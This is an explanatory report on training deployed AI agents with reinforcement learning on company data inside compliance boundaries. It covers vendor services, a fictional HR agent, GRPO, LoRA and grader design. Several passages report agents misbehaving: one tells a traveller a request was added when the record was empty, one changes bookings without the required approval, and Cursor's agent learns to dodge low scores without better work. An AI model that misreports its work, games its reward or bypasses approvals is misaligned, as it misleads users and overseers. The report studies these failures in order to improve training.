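# Training deployed AI agents on private company data: how reinforcement learning inside a compliance boundary works, and what can go wrong

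## What it means for an agent to learn inside a compliance boundary

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as search, email or a database. Many companies rent the model from a supplier and use it unchanged, but a company can also train it further on its own material, such as policies, records of past work and staff corrections to the agent's answers. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because the material is confidential and often personal, suppliers offer to run the training inside the customer's compliance boundary, the set of technical, contractual and legal limits within which an organisation must store and process its data. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), the post that launched a service of the same name, uses that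 wording.

### An agent that handles leave requests

Wexcombe is a fictional freight company with 6,000 employees and an HR agent that answers questions about leave and files leave requests. An employee asks the agent whether she can carry five unused days into next year, and requests the first week of March off. The model inside the agent writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Some of that text is a tool call, a line in a fixed format that requests an action, for example a search of the leave policy. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, detects the line, runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, the agent has found the carry-over rule, looked up the employee's balance, entered a request in the HR database and written a reply. The full record of the attempt, with every message, tool call and result,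 is called a trajectory.

The model's output at each step depends on the text it has received and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and ordinary use does not change them. If the agent books a half-day as a full day on Monday and someone in HR corrects the entry by hand, the model will still have the same weights on Tuesday.

Further training would change the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. HR staff might collect 800 past questions with replies they approve of, and training would make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the agent works through practice requests in a training environment, which is a copy or simulation of Wexcombe's systems. A grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score, called the reward, so nobody has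 to write out the right reply. A grader for leave requests might check the dates, the type of leave and whether the line manager received a notice. Training then adjusts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable.

Vendors make much the same distinction. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, the data company's November 2026 announcement of a training service, describes a customer service agent that learns escalation policy from good examples, and learns from measured outcomes when to open a ticket, call the billing system or hand over to a human. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Tuning, an older product than Frontier Tuning, gives an example close to Wexcombe's. If an answer about vacation policy receives positive feedback, the model learns to reuse it in similar contexts, and if someone flags an answer for tone or content, the model learns to avoid the pattern.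 A positive rating shows that an employee liked the answer, but the answer may still not match the policy.

Wexcombe already has most of the data this training needs. It has documents such as the leave policy and staff handbook, transcripts of past conversations between employees and HR, and tool logs, which show what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace that each run of an agent leaves as the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer. Staff corrections are more useful per item, since a corrected reply can serve directly as an example for supervised fine-tuning. Wexcombe also has outcomes, such as whether the employee reopened the ticket or payroll had to reverse the entry. Snowflake lists issue resolution, policy compliance, latency and cost as outcomes that can drive reinforcement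 learning. Outcomes are easy to collect because nobody has to label them, but they are indirect, since a ticket may also stay closed because the employee gave up and phoned a colleague.

### Three places to store what an agent learns

People say that an agent "learns" when something from its past changes what it does later, which can happen without any training. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify learning by where the change is stored. CL1 is learning within the current session, CL2 is learning through an external store, and CL3 is learning that alters the system's own parameters.

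| Place | Label | What Wexcombe's agent might keep there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | CL1 | This employee works three days a week | Until the session ends |
| External store (memory, retrieved documents, skills) | CL2 | The new leave policy; a written procedure for half-days | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Weights | CL3 | A tendency to check the contract type before quoting an allowance | Until further training changes it or the company returns to an earlier version |

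In their formal version, the system has an internal state *z*<sub>s,t</sub> after turn *t* of session *s*, and its reply to an input *x* is a random draw from the distribution *p*(· | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x*). In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value *z*<sub>0,0</sub>, so the same question has the same distribution of replies regardless of who asks it or when. Each kind of learning lets a different part of *z* change: the text of the conversation, the contents of the store, or the weights.

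Much of what vendors sell as agent improvement takes place in the external store. For example, a skill is a written procedure that the agent loads when a task requires it. Komma and colleagues describe a Microsoft method for deriving skills from traces in which an agent keeps making the same mistake. For Wexcombe's half-day problem, a skill might be two sentences about which field to fill in. An HR manager could read it, disagree with it and delete it. In this report, "context adaptation" means changes to instructions, retrieved documents, memory or skills that leave the weights fixed, as distinct from training.

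This distinction is less clear in products, because one tool may offer both. Microsoft's Agent Optimizer proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). The optimizer never changes a production agent automatically; the developer compares the candidate with the version in use and decides whether to release it (Brady, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

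Only the third place involves weight training, and even that fits Pacchiardi and colleagues' CL3 category loosely. CL3 also covers changes to an agent's architecture, and their main concern excludes one-off fine-tuning that a user initiates, because it lacks continuous and autonomous adaptation. If Wexcombe tuned its agent every spring, tested the result and then published it, the agent would be a borderline case. If Wexcombe let each week's conversations update the weights, which is live-use training, the agent would be a central case. They note that such learning can run separately for each user or centrally, through updates to a single model. Wexcombe would almost certainly update a single model, so a habit learned from drivers' requests would also shape the agent's answers to office staff.

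### What the boundary consists of

The technical layer of a compliance boundary determines where the data sits and which people and programs can reach it. Its basic unit is the tenant, one customer's isolated share of a cloud service. *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a notice to administrators reposted by the IT services company itelio, describes how this layer works for Copilot Tuning. A user selects content in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and the service keeps a snapshot of it in a tenant-isolated environment. Administrators can limit tuning to particular people or groups through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. During the public preview, traffic from EU customers stays within the EU Data Boundary, while the service may process other customers' traffic in other regions. Copilot Tuning is off for customers who pay for stricter guarantees on storage location, unless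 they formally waive those guarantees.

A snapshot inside the boundary loses some of the original's protections. Data loss prevention policies, which stop staff from copying or sending sensitive content, do not apply to the snapshot, and Microsoft describes this in the notice as a deviation that administrators should know about. The snapshot also does not update automatically when the original changes. If Wexcombe raises its carry-over limit from five days to eight, the live policy document will have the new figure at once, but the training copy will still have the old one, and so may the tuned weights until someone retrains the agent.

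Identity also matters after training. Microsoft wrote in its launch post for Frontier Tuning that tuned models inherit access controls, so only people who could see the underlying data can use a model built from it. On a strict reading, Wexcombe could not train its agent on confidential sick-leave files and then offer it to all 6,000 employees, because most of them aren't allowed to see those files. For Copilot Tuning, Microsoft promises instead that tuned agents return only information the user has permission to see. That depends on controlling the model's output, which is harder to verify than controlling who can use the model.

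The contractual layer is a set of promises about use. Microsoft (2025) stated when it announced Copilot Tuning that it does not use customer data to train foundation models, the general models it offers to everyone, and it repeats in its documentation that tuned models are private. Contracts can bind the customer too. Microsoft now licenses the weights of its own MAI models to companies that want to adapt them, but *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the weights may run only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A company that trains such a model on years of its records cannot move it to another provider.

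The law also applies, whatever the contract promises. Microsoft's overview of Copilot Tuning treats the customer as the data controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data and carries the legal duties that follow. Those duties include having the rights to any copyrighted training material and retraining the model if a person whose data was used to train it submits a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

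All three layers cover who holds the data and where, but not what the model learns from it or how it then behaves. Suppose Wexcombe's HR staff wrongly refused carry-over to part-time employees for two years. An agent that trains on those tickets can learn to refuse it too, even if every file stays in the tenant and Microsoft keeps all its promises. Microsoft does not treat the question of how the model behaves as settled. Its research group's mission statement, in *Frontier Tuning Research and Applied Science*, includes studying how to guarantee robustness and alignment "under distribution shift", meaning when conditions in use differ from those in training.

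### From reinforcement fine-tuning to Frontier Tuning

OpenAI offered reinforcement learning on customers' own data as a research programme before Microsoft turned it into a workplace product. *SHIPMAS DAY 2* (2024), from the newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week, dates the announcement to 6 December 2024, and OpenAI's *12 days* lists it as the second in a series of daily launches. In the presentation, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI's head of research told viewers they would be able to tune o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on their own datasets, and stressed that this differed from standard fine-tuning. OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning platform in May 2026.

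Microsoft announced Copilot Tuning on 19 May 2025 for organisations with at least 5,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. It pitched the product at companies without data scientists, giving the example of a law firm that builds an agent to draft documents in the firm's own style. The documentation divides tuning into context, tools and model, and only model tuning changes the model's weights, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The existing agent stays in use during a model-tuning run, and evaluation results determine whether the new version is ready to publish. According to a later notice, itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft would pause the tuning option and discard unfinished runs on 20 August 2026, but agents that already had tuned models would keep them. Microsoft planned to bring tuning back in Copilot Studio, its tool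 for building agents, with a new architecture based on skills, a preview from September 2026 and general release from December.

Frontier Tuning followed on 2 June 2026, in a private preview that customers could access only through Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft describes it as three parts that work together.

Microsoft runs a managed "Reinforcement Learning Environment" in which the agent practises on real workflows with virtualised tools, so a practice run at Wexcombe would not file a real leave request. The environment also operates when an employee asks a real question. During the exchange, it tries several models from both Microsoft and OpenAI and looks for the most promising path before it returns an answer.

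The second part is the company's inputs: its content, processes, conventions, terminology and workflows. Microsoft said it would soon support transcripts, knowledge bases and Microsoft 365 files as inputs for agents built in Copilot Studio.

The output includes tuned models, embeddings (numerical representations of text that help with search), skills, the logic that coordinates the steps of a task, and a runtime harness, all of which stay inside the compliance boundary. Microsoft also claims that the system improves continuously as it learns from each interaction, but doesn't specify which of these changes each time. Adding a skill leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas using the interaction in a training run gives Wexcombe a new model to test.

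By November 2026, customers could work on weights more directly. Microsoft announced the licensing of MAI weights at its Ignite conference on 17 November, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Brady describes Programmed Training, a public preview in which the customer writes the training procedure and Microsoft supplies the processors.

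Microsoft and its customers report large gains. Microsoft AI's product page, *Microsoft Frontier Tuning*, reports that Optimizely, which makes software for testing websites, raised a Microsoft model's score on a code generation test from 66.1 to 83.6. The claim closest to Wexcombe's case comes from Microsoft's head of employee experience, who says in the launch post that successful task completion in the company's own HR work rose from 13% to 87%. The post does not include the number of tasks, how success was defined or who judged it. It also does not separate the gain from changing the weights from the gain from changing the skills, search and harness at the same time.

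Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Bersin's company was a launch partner and supplied its HR research for the project, and he writes that the system retrained itself on that research. He also says people trust the answers because each one comes with a source. An agent's citations usually come from documents it retrieves, so part of what those users valued may have come from the external store.

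## How company records and feedback change an agent's weights

Wexcombe's closed HR tickets show what employees asked for and what staff did in response. To use them for reinforcement learning, Wexcombe needs to turn them into tasks the agent can attempt many times, with a way to score each attempt. Training repeats a cycle of attempts, scores and weight changes. Staff then test the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) before deploying it.

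### Turning old tickets into practice tasks

Suppose HR turns 400 closed tickets into training tasks. For each one, someone writes down the employee's opening request, the leave records as they stood that day, and the records as they should have looked afterwards. HR can't simply copy the last item from the ticket, because staff sometimes decided wrongly, as when they refused carry-over to part-time employees. Four hundred tasks would be plenty for a first run, since OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. OpenAI's platform accepts at most 50,000.

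Some of the 400 will be useless. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, its attempts all get the same score, so training has no better attempts to reinforce. For ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for testing and training office agents, researchers ran the starting model several times on candidate tasks and kept only those with mixed results. This left 187 tasks, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an account on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers.

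The agent also needs a training environment. Wexcombe's would hold a copy of the leave database with invented employees, tools that write only to that copy, and a second language model that plays the employee. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the ThinkingBox paper, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give their simulated user a goal and facts that it reveals only when the agent asks. They also reset the database before each attempt and keep the attempts in separate sessions. Otherwise, if the first attempt booked an employee's last five days of leave, the second would fail because none remained.

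Training is more useful when the agent has the same harness it uses at work. Cursor trains Composer, the coding agent in its code editor, in the deployed product's harness with equivalent tools, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Companies that already use an agent may not have to rebuild it for training. *Agent Lightning v1.0*, by Zhiyuan He and Yuqing Yang (2026), presents a Microsoft framework that connects existing agents to reinforcement learning.

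Copies of company data go out of date, though. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent for financial advisers that practised on a replica of the firm's data, which the firm refreshed weekly. After someone renamed a field in a live system, the grader gave every attempt zero for accuracy for two days.

Once the environment works, the agent attempts each task several times. The attempts differ because the agent's output is partly random. Liu uses eight attempts per request, after finding that four gave unstable results and sixteen used more compute for little benefit.

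### How scores become changes in the weights

Li, Liu and their colleagues in the field mostly compare attempts at the same task with one another, using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For a group of attempts with rewards *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* is its standard deviation. In practice the program adds a tiny constant to *σ* so that it never divides by zero.

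For example, an agent might attempt the same leave request four times. The grader gives each attempt 0.4 for the right dates, 0.4 for the right type of leave and 0.2 for notifying the line manager.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything right | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 2 | Wrong type of leave | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong dates | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong dates and wrong type | 0.2 | −1.41 |

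The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from it are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, and the square root of 0.08 is about 0.283. Dividing 0.4 by 0.283 gives 1.41.

The training program then calculates how to change each trainable weight slightly to make the text of attempt 1 more probable and the text of attempt 4 less probable. Attempts 2 and 3 have no effect, although each contains a mistake that HR would want to correct. The program averages the changes over a batch of tasks, adjusts the weights by one small step, and has the adjusted model produce new attempts. The ThinkingBox researchers took 50 such steps, whereas Liu's training settled after about 8,000.

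According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*, GRPO spreads an attempt's final reward evenly over every token, the small unit of text that a model writes at each step. If the agent opens the wrong employee's file in one attempt, notices, and then does everything right, training makes the wrong lookup more probable along with the rest. Training cancels this out only over many other attempts that include the same lookup and score low.

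Dividing by the standard deviation also has the drawback of magnifying small differences in reward. If the four rewards were 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of one hundredth would change the weights as much as a difference of four tenths. Cursor leaves out the division because it greatly magnified small differences in behaviour in groups where every attempt was equally correct.

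### Limiting how far the model moves

The rewards at Wexcombe cover leave requests, but the weights also hold everything else the model can do. Training programs therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over text that the new model writes, of

log (probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

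If the new model writes a phrase with probability 0.6 and the starting model would have written it with probability 0.3, that phrase contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence, an average that measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. The program maximises the reward minus *β* times this average, so a larger *β* keeps the model closer to where it began. Cursor uses a KL term of this kind to stabilise Composer's training. The program usually measures the distance on text from the practice tasks, so the penalty only indirectly protects behaviour that those tasks never call for.

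Liu's version of GRPO also limits how much any single attempt can change the weights. The program divides the attempt's probability under the new weights by its probability under a reference model. Once this ratio rises to 1.2 for a good attempt, or falls to 0.8 for a bad one, that attempt stops changing the weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of values that training can change. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two smaller matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 32 columns and *A* with 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The number 32 is called the adapter's rank. *W* has about 16.8 million numbers, whereas *A* and *B* together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.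 Wexcombe could store the adapter as a separate file and run the original model without it.

Li and colleagues trained some models with LoRA and one by changing all its weights. A LoRA adapter raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 5.65% to 13.33%. Changing all the weights of the larger Qwen3.8-27B raised its success rate from 51.70% to 60.78%. The two models had such different success rates before training that these results don't show which technique works better.

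After a number of training steps, the company should test the resulting checkpoint against the version in use, on tasks kept out of training, and deploy it only if it does better. Spending limits can interfere with this choice. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, where customers can tune two OpenAI models by reinforcement learning, the service pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then resume the job or deploy the most recent checkpoint, which is determined by when spending reached the limit rather than by test results.

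### Who or what does the grading

The simplest grader is an exact check, a few lines of code that compare the agent's answer with a stored one. In OpenAI's guide, the example task is to say whether a company's security policy covers a customer's question, and the code checks whether the model's label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") matches the expected one. Exact checks are fast and consistent, but an answer can match for the wrong reason. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to write database queries and warn that two queries can produce the same result without having the same meaning. At Wexcombe, a search for staff with more than five unused days and a search for staff with five or more return the same list as long as nobody has exactly five. Zhu and colleagues changed the reward to deal with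 this and had experts verify the training set.

A second model can judge free-text answers. In OpenAI's example, the judge scores the explanation that accompanies the label, from 0 for an invented policy to 1 for full agreement with the real one. A single overall score leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, so Scale, which sells AI training data and services, recommends breaking a subjective task into a checklist. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, tried this at Scale by training a rank-32 adapter for a 14-billion-weight model on 3,000 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each checklist item as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential items passed. On a separate benchmark, the share of tasks where the agent met at least three quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Scale made both the training set and the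 benchmark, so the result is good evidence that a model can learn from this kind of reward, but weaker evidence of how the model would do on another company's work.

Human ratings don't require a stored answer, and HR staff can notice things nobody thought to put on a checklist. But collecting ratings is slow, and raters disagree. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, training on human preferences mostly changes the style of a model's language and improves its ability less. Wexcombe might use ratings to teach its agent to refuse requests politely, but they would be a poor way to teach it to count working days.

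When an agent acts on other systems, a program can also check its work by inspecting those systems after it has finished. If the employee asked for the first week of March off, the program can read the leave database to check that the week was recorded for that employee and that nothing else changed.

### ThinkingBox grades the records

Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, introduced ThinkingBox to grade agents on the records they leave behind, because an agent can appear to succeed when it has failed. In one of Microsoft's test cases, an agent told a traveller that it had added a quiet room request to the booking, but the special requests field was empty. A model judge that read only the conversation could easily have given the agent full marks.

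Each ThinkingBox task specifies a starting database, a user with a goal, a set of tools and a list of checks that the agent cannot see. Every check *c*<sub>i</sub> returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *c*<sub>m</sub>

One failed check makes the verdict 0. The agent may take any route to the right result, but it fails if it changes a record it should have left alone. In one HR task, an employee asks to enrol in her remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to find out which ones she already has, add only the missing ones, and leave the ticket pending until she completes them.

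The benchmark has 507 tasks in five fields: retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Li and colleagues wrote the records themselves instead of using customers' data. They ran each model 20 times on each task. The same verdict then served as the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on tasks outside the benchmark.

| Result on 507 benchmark tasks | Before training | After 50 steps |
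|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all 10,140 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Kundu and Milletari (2026) give an example in *ThinkingBox* that would apply directly to Wexcombe. A traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, in 15 of 20 attempts, the model made the change without approval, refunded the money and marked the ticket as solved. After training, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. PyTorchKR adds that every record was correct in 19 of those 20.

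The training mainly made the model more consistent. It passed far more tasks on every attempt, but the number it passed at least once fell by seven. The researchers call this sharpening and suggest that the model concentrated on approaches that worked repeatedly and lost some rarer ones. Cursor reports that Composer 2 improved both its average result and its best result out of several attempts, so this narrowing isn't inevitable. Wexcombe would probably accept the narrowing for leave requests, since employees want the same correct answer every time and an agent that only occasionally succeeds wouldn't help them.

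Even after training, the model was much less consistent than the best commercial models. GPT-6 Astra had a lower average success rate, at 58.31%, but it passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20.

It is also unclear how far the gain would extend to unfamiliar work. Microsoft's post about the training calls the benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning that its tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. But PyTorchKR found that the notes published with the code describe the benchmark as new tasks in the same fields and explicitly don't claim that it is out-of-distribution. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't compare the two sets. The test conditions were also mild, because the simulated user cooperates and never changes its requests. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include checks on the agent's final message, so in the other 477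 an agent could leave the records correct, tell the employee something false about them, and still pass.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

Suppose Wexcombe scores each attempt on whether the agent completed the request and whether it followed policy. An agent that books the leave without the required approval gets 1 for completion and 0 for policy. If the grader averages the two scores, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it multiplies them, the reward is 1 × 0 = 0.

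The difference matters because GRPO compares the attempts in a group. Suppose the other three attempts skip the approval like the first, but also book the wrong week, so they score 0 either way. With the sum, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the first attempt has an advantage of +1.73. Training would make the agent more likely to book leave without approval, because the other attempts were worse. With the product, all four rewards are 0 and the weights don't change.

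For its security questionnaire, OpenAI's guide adds two equally weighted scores, one for the label and one for the explanation. Adding scores is harmless when a partly right answer has some value. Multiplying them also has a drawback, because an agent that stops and does nothing gets 0, the same as one that breaks policy. An HR manager would much prefer the agent that does nothing, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

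Liu combines the two approaches. The total reward in ToolRLA is a sum of four parts:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> + *R*<sub>correctness</sub> + *R*<sub>efficiency</sub> + *R*<sub>compliance</sub>

The first three range from 0 to 1. Correctness is the product of three scores, which measure whether the agent named only tools that exist, what share of the required tools it used, and how accurate the inputs were. Compliance is 0 if the agent kept to the financial rules and −10 if it broke one, for example by guaranteeing a return. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a rule therefore scores 3 − 10 = −7, which is lower than the score of a compliant attempt that achieved nothing.

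In theory, any penalty larger than 3 would put every violation below every compliant attempt, but Liu found that 5 was too small in practice and that 20 brought no further gain. A large penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between the compliant attempts in a group. With rewards of 3, 2.5, 2 and −7, the advantages are about +0.70, +0.58, +0.45 and −1.73, so the program learns a lot about the violation but little about which compliant attempt was best.

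Liu tested the parts on 500 requests from the advisory firm. With correctness scored as a product, the agent completed 88% of requests and made tool errors on 15%. With correctness scored as a sum, it completed 80% and made tool errors on 22%, slightly worse than an agent trained on a pass-or-fail score. Partial credit helped only when it couldn't make up for choosing the wrong tool.

Compared with the firm's previous system, a chain of separate models, the finished agent raised completion from 62% to 91% and cut tool errors from 38% to 14% and rule violations from 12% to 0.8%. Part of this improvement comes from replacing the old design. Liu attributes most of the improvement in compliance to a later stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which compliance officers compared pairs of replies and the model learned to favour the ones they chose. Before that stage, the agent answered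 a question about a client's withdrawals by adding that she might be losing confidence in the market. The automatic compliance check allowed this, but the officers would not have. Their 2,038 comparisons took about three weeks of part-time work. They agreed on 84% of them, and a third officer settled the rest.

So the penalty of 10 caught the obvious violations, and people had to teach the agent to avoid the subtler ones. But the evidence for the whole system is thin. Liu is the only author and has no affiliation, and the 500 test requests are private. Liu also attributes the same rise in completion, from 88% to 91%, to the preference stage in one place and to three months of retraining on failures in another.

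### Learning from real users at Cursor

In a simulated training environment, an agent's mistakes affect nobody, and the same request can be repeated as often as the grader needs. The weak point is the simulated user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it's much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and that training on real interactions removes the error that comes from simulating users. Cursor therefore trains Composer on live use as well as in simulated environments.

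The company first did this with Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in a simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

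which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model thus learns to stay silent when a suggestion is unlikely to please. The fixed value of 0 for silence is useful because live use offers no group of attempts to compare, just as a real Wexcombe employee requests her week in March once and the agent can't file it four times to see which version she likes. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before.

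Cursor trains Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks, with a fuller version of the loop. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint into reward signals. A training program then uses these signals to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs regression tests to check whether the new checkpoint does worse than the previous one on any tasks, including those in CursorBench, which come from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. If it finds no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting interactions again. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions of the agent in a day.

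Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data comes from the model it is training, which researchers call on-policy data. The update estimates how changing the current model's weights would change its reward, which requires examples of that model's own behaviour. If a new checkpoint of Wexcombe's agent no longer books half-days as full days, last month's conversations will still contain many examples of that mistake and few of the mistakes the agent makes now. Jackson and colleagues add that user responses are a noisy signal even when the data is current, and that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

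Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

A comparison between live users is stronger evidence than a rising score in training, but Cursor gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that supply the reward. They show that training increased roughly what it was meant to increase, but they are weaker evidence of the code's quality a month later. Cursor has had to correct the reward when Composer learned to avoid low scores without doing better work.

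Most companies could not copy this loop, because Cursor pools the use of many customers to train one model. Training within a single tenant can use only that customer's data. If each of Wexcombe's 6,000 employees had one conversation a week with the HR agent, at 3,000 tokens each, the company would collect 18 million tokens a week and need more than a year to reach one billion. By then, most of the data would come from outdated versions of the agent, unless Wexcombe had left the weights unchanged all year. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they don't explain how Cursor would get enough data from each one.

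For a company of Wexcombe's size, practice in a training environment is the more realistic choice. It can generate thousands of current attempts overnight from a few hundred tasks, and live use can supply new tasks. The advisory firm in Liu's paper added verified failures from real use to its practice set every two or three weeks.

### Conditions for the training to work

OpenAI's guide gives several conditions that a customer can check before paying for a run. One is that qualified experts, working separately with the same information as the model, should reach the same answer. Wexcombe could test this by giving five HR officers the same 50 old leave requests. If they split three to two over whether a part-time driver may carry over days, no grader can reward the right answer until someone settles the policy.

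The model must also succeed some of the time already, because reinforcement learning strengthens good attempts. The small model that Li and colleagues trained with LoRA fits this pattern. Training raised its success rate from 19.90% to 41.89% in retail, but only from 2.33% to 3.37% in IT and HR support.

Questions used in training should be hard to answer correctly by guessing. If the agent can answer a carry-over question with just "yes" or "no", it will be right about half the time without reading the policy, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning preceded a lucky answer. OpenAI suggests using more answer categories or open-ended answers. Wexcombe could ask for the number of days and the clause that allows them, which are much harder to guess.

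A task can meet all these conditions and still not need reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends retrieval when the model lacks facts, prompting and then supervised fine-tuning when it gets a format wrong, and reinforcement learning in an environment when an agent fails across long workflows with many tool calls. Wexcombe's new carry-over limit is a fact, so it belongs in a document the agent can look up. A two-sentence skill might fix the half-day error. A better candidate for training is an agent that reads the right policy and has the right instructions but still loses track halfway through a request with six tool calls.

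## Three views on whether deployed agents should be trained on company data

Even when a task suits reinforcement learning, a company may be unsure whether to change its agent's weights. Microsoft, Scale and Amazon sell this training and recommend it for work that an agent can't learn from documents alone. Other developers, including another part of Microsoft, improve agents by editing their instructions and skills. Some researchers in AI safety and governance worry about any change to the weights after release, because a model's safety test results apply only to the version that was tested.

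### Train the weights inside the boundary

Retrieval can give Wexcombe's agent the carry-over rule. An experienced HR officer also knows which record to open first, when to ask about an odd request, and when to involve the line manager, but few companies write this down. Ashish Chaturvedi of the analyst firm HFS Research told CIO.com that Microsoft's knowledge services give an agent the "map" and Frontier Tuning gives it the "muscle memory" (*Microsoft’s Frontier Tuning aims to teach AI how enterprises work*, 2026). Stephanie Walter of HyperFRAME Research agreed that some workflows require a system to learn the company's preferred process and patterns of judgement, but she would reserve tuning for high-value work where retrieval isn't enough.

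People's work is often the best record of how they work. Microsoft regards the traces that an agent leaves inside an organisation as the most valuable training data, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026*. Competitors don't have those traces, so there is also a commercial argument for training on them. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, the speaker contrasts renting a shared model with building one's own, and calls the customer's training environments and tuned models its "moat". Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* promises that a customer's institutional knowledge "becomes part of the model, and it stays yours", but customers can run the licensed MAI weights only in Azure.

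Supporters also expect to save money, because a small model trained on one job may replace a large general model that costs more per request. In February 2026 Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, its AI platform, to two open models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The customer supplies a small set of prompts and a grader, and the data stays in Amazon's secure environment throughout, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). AWS says customers can use smaller, faster and cheaper models while keeping quality high, but it gives no measurements.

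Scale does give measurements in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025). Scale worked with a global law firm and used about 4,000 questions on 30 real contracts of 20 to 100 pages, with reference answers that practising lawyers had checked. The agent worked step by step, opening pages and searching by exact text or by meaning, then answered from what it had found. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Scale trained Qwen3 models of several sizes with GRPO.

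Training raised accuracy by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The best tuned model reached 83.6%, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5, the best untuned model. GPT-5 was tested both with the search tools and with the whole contract in its input, and a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion weights beat it in the second setup.

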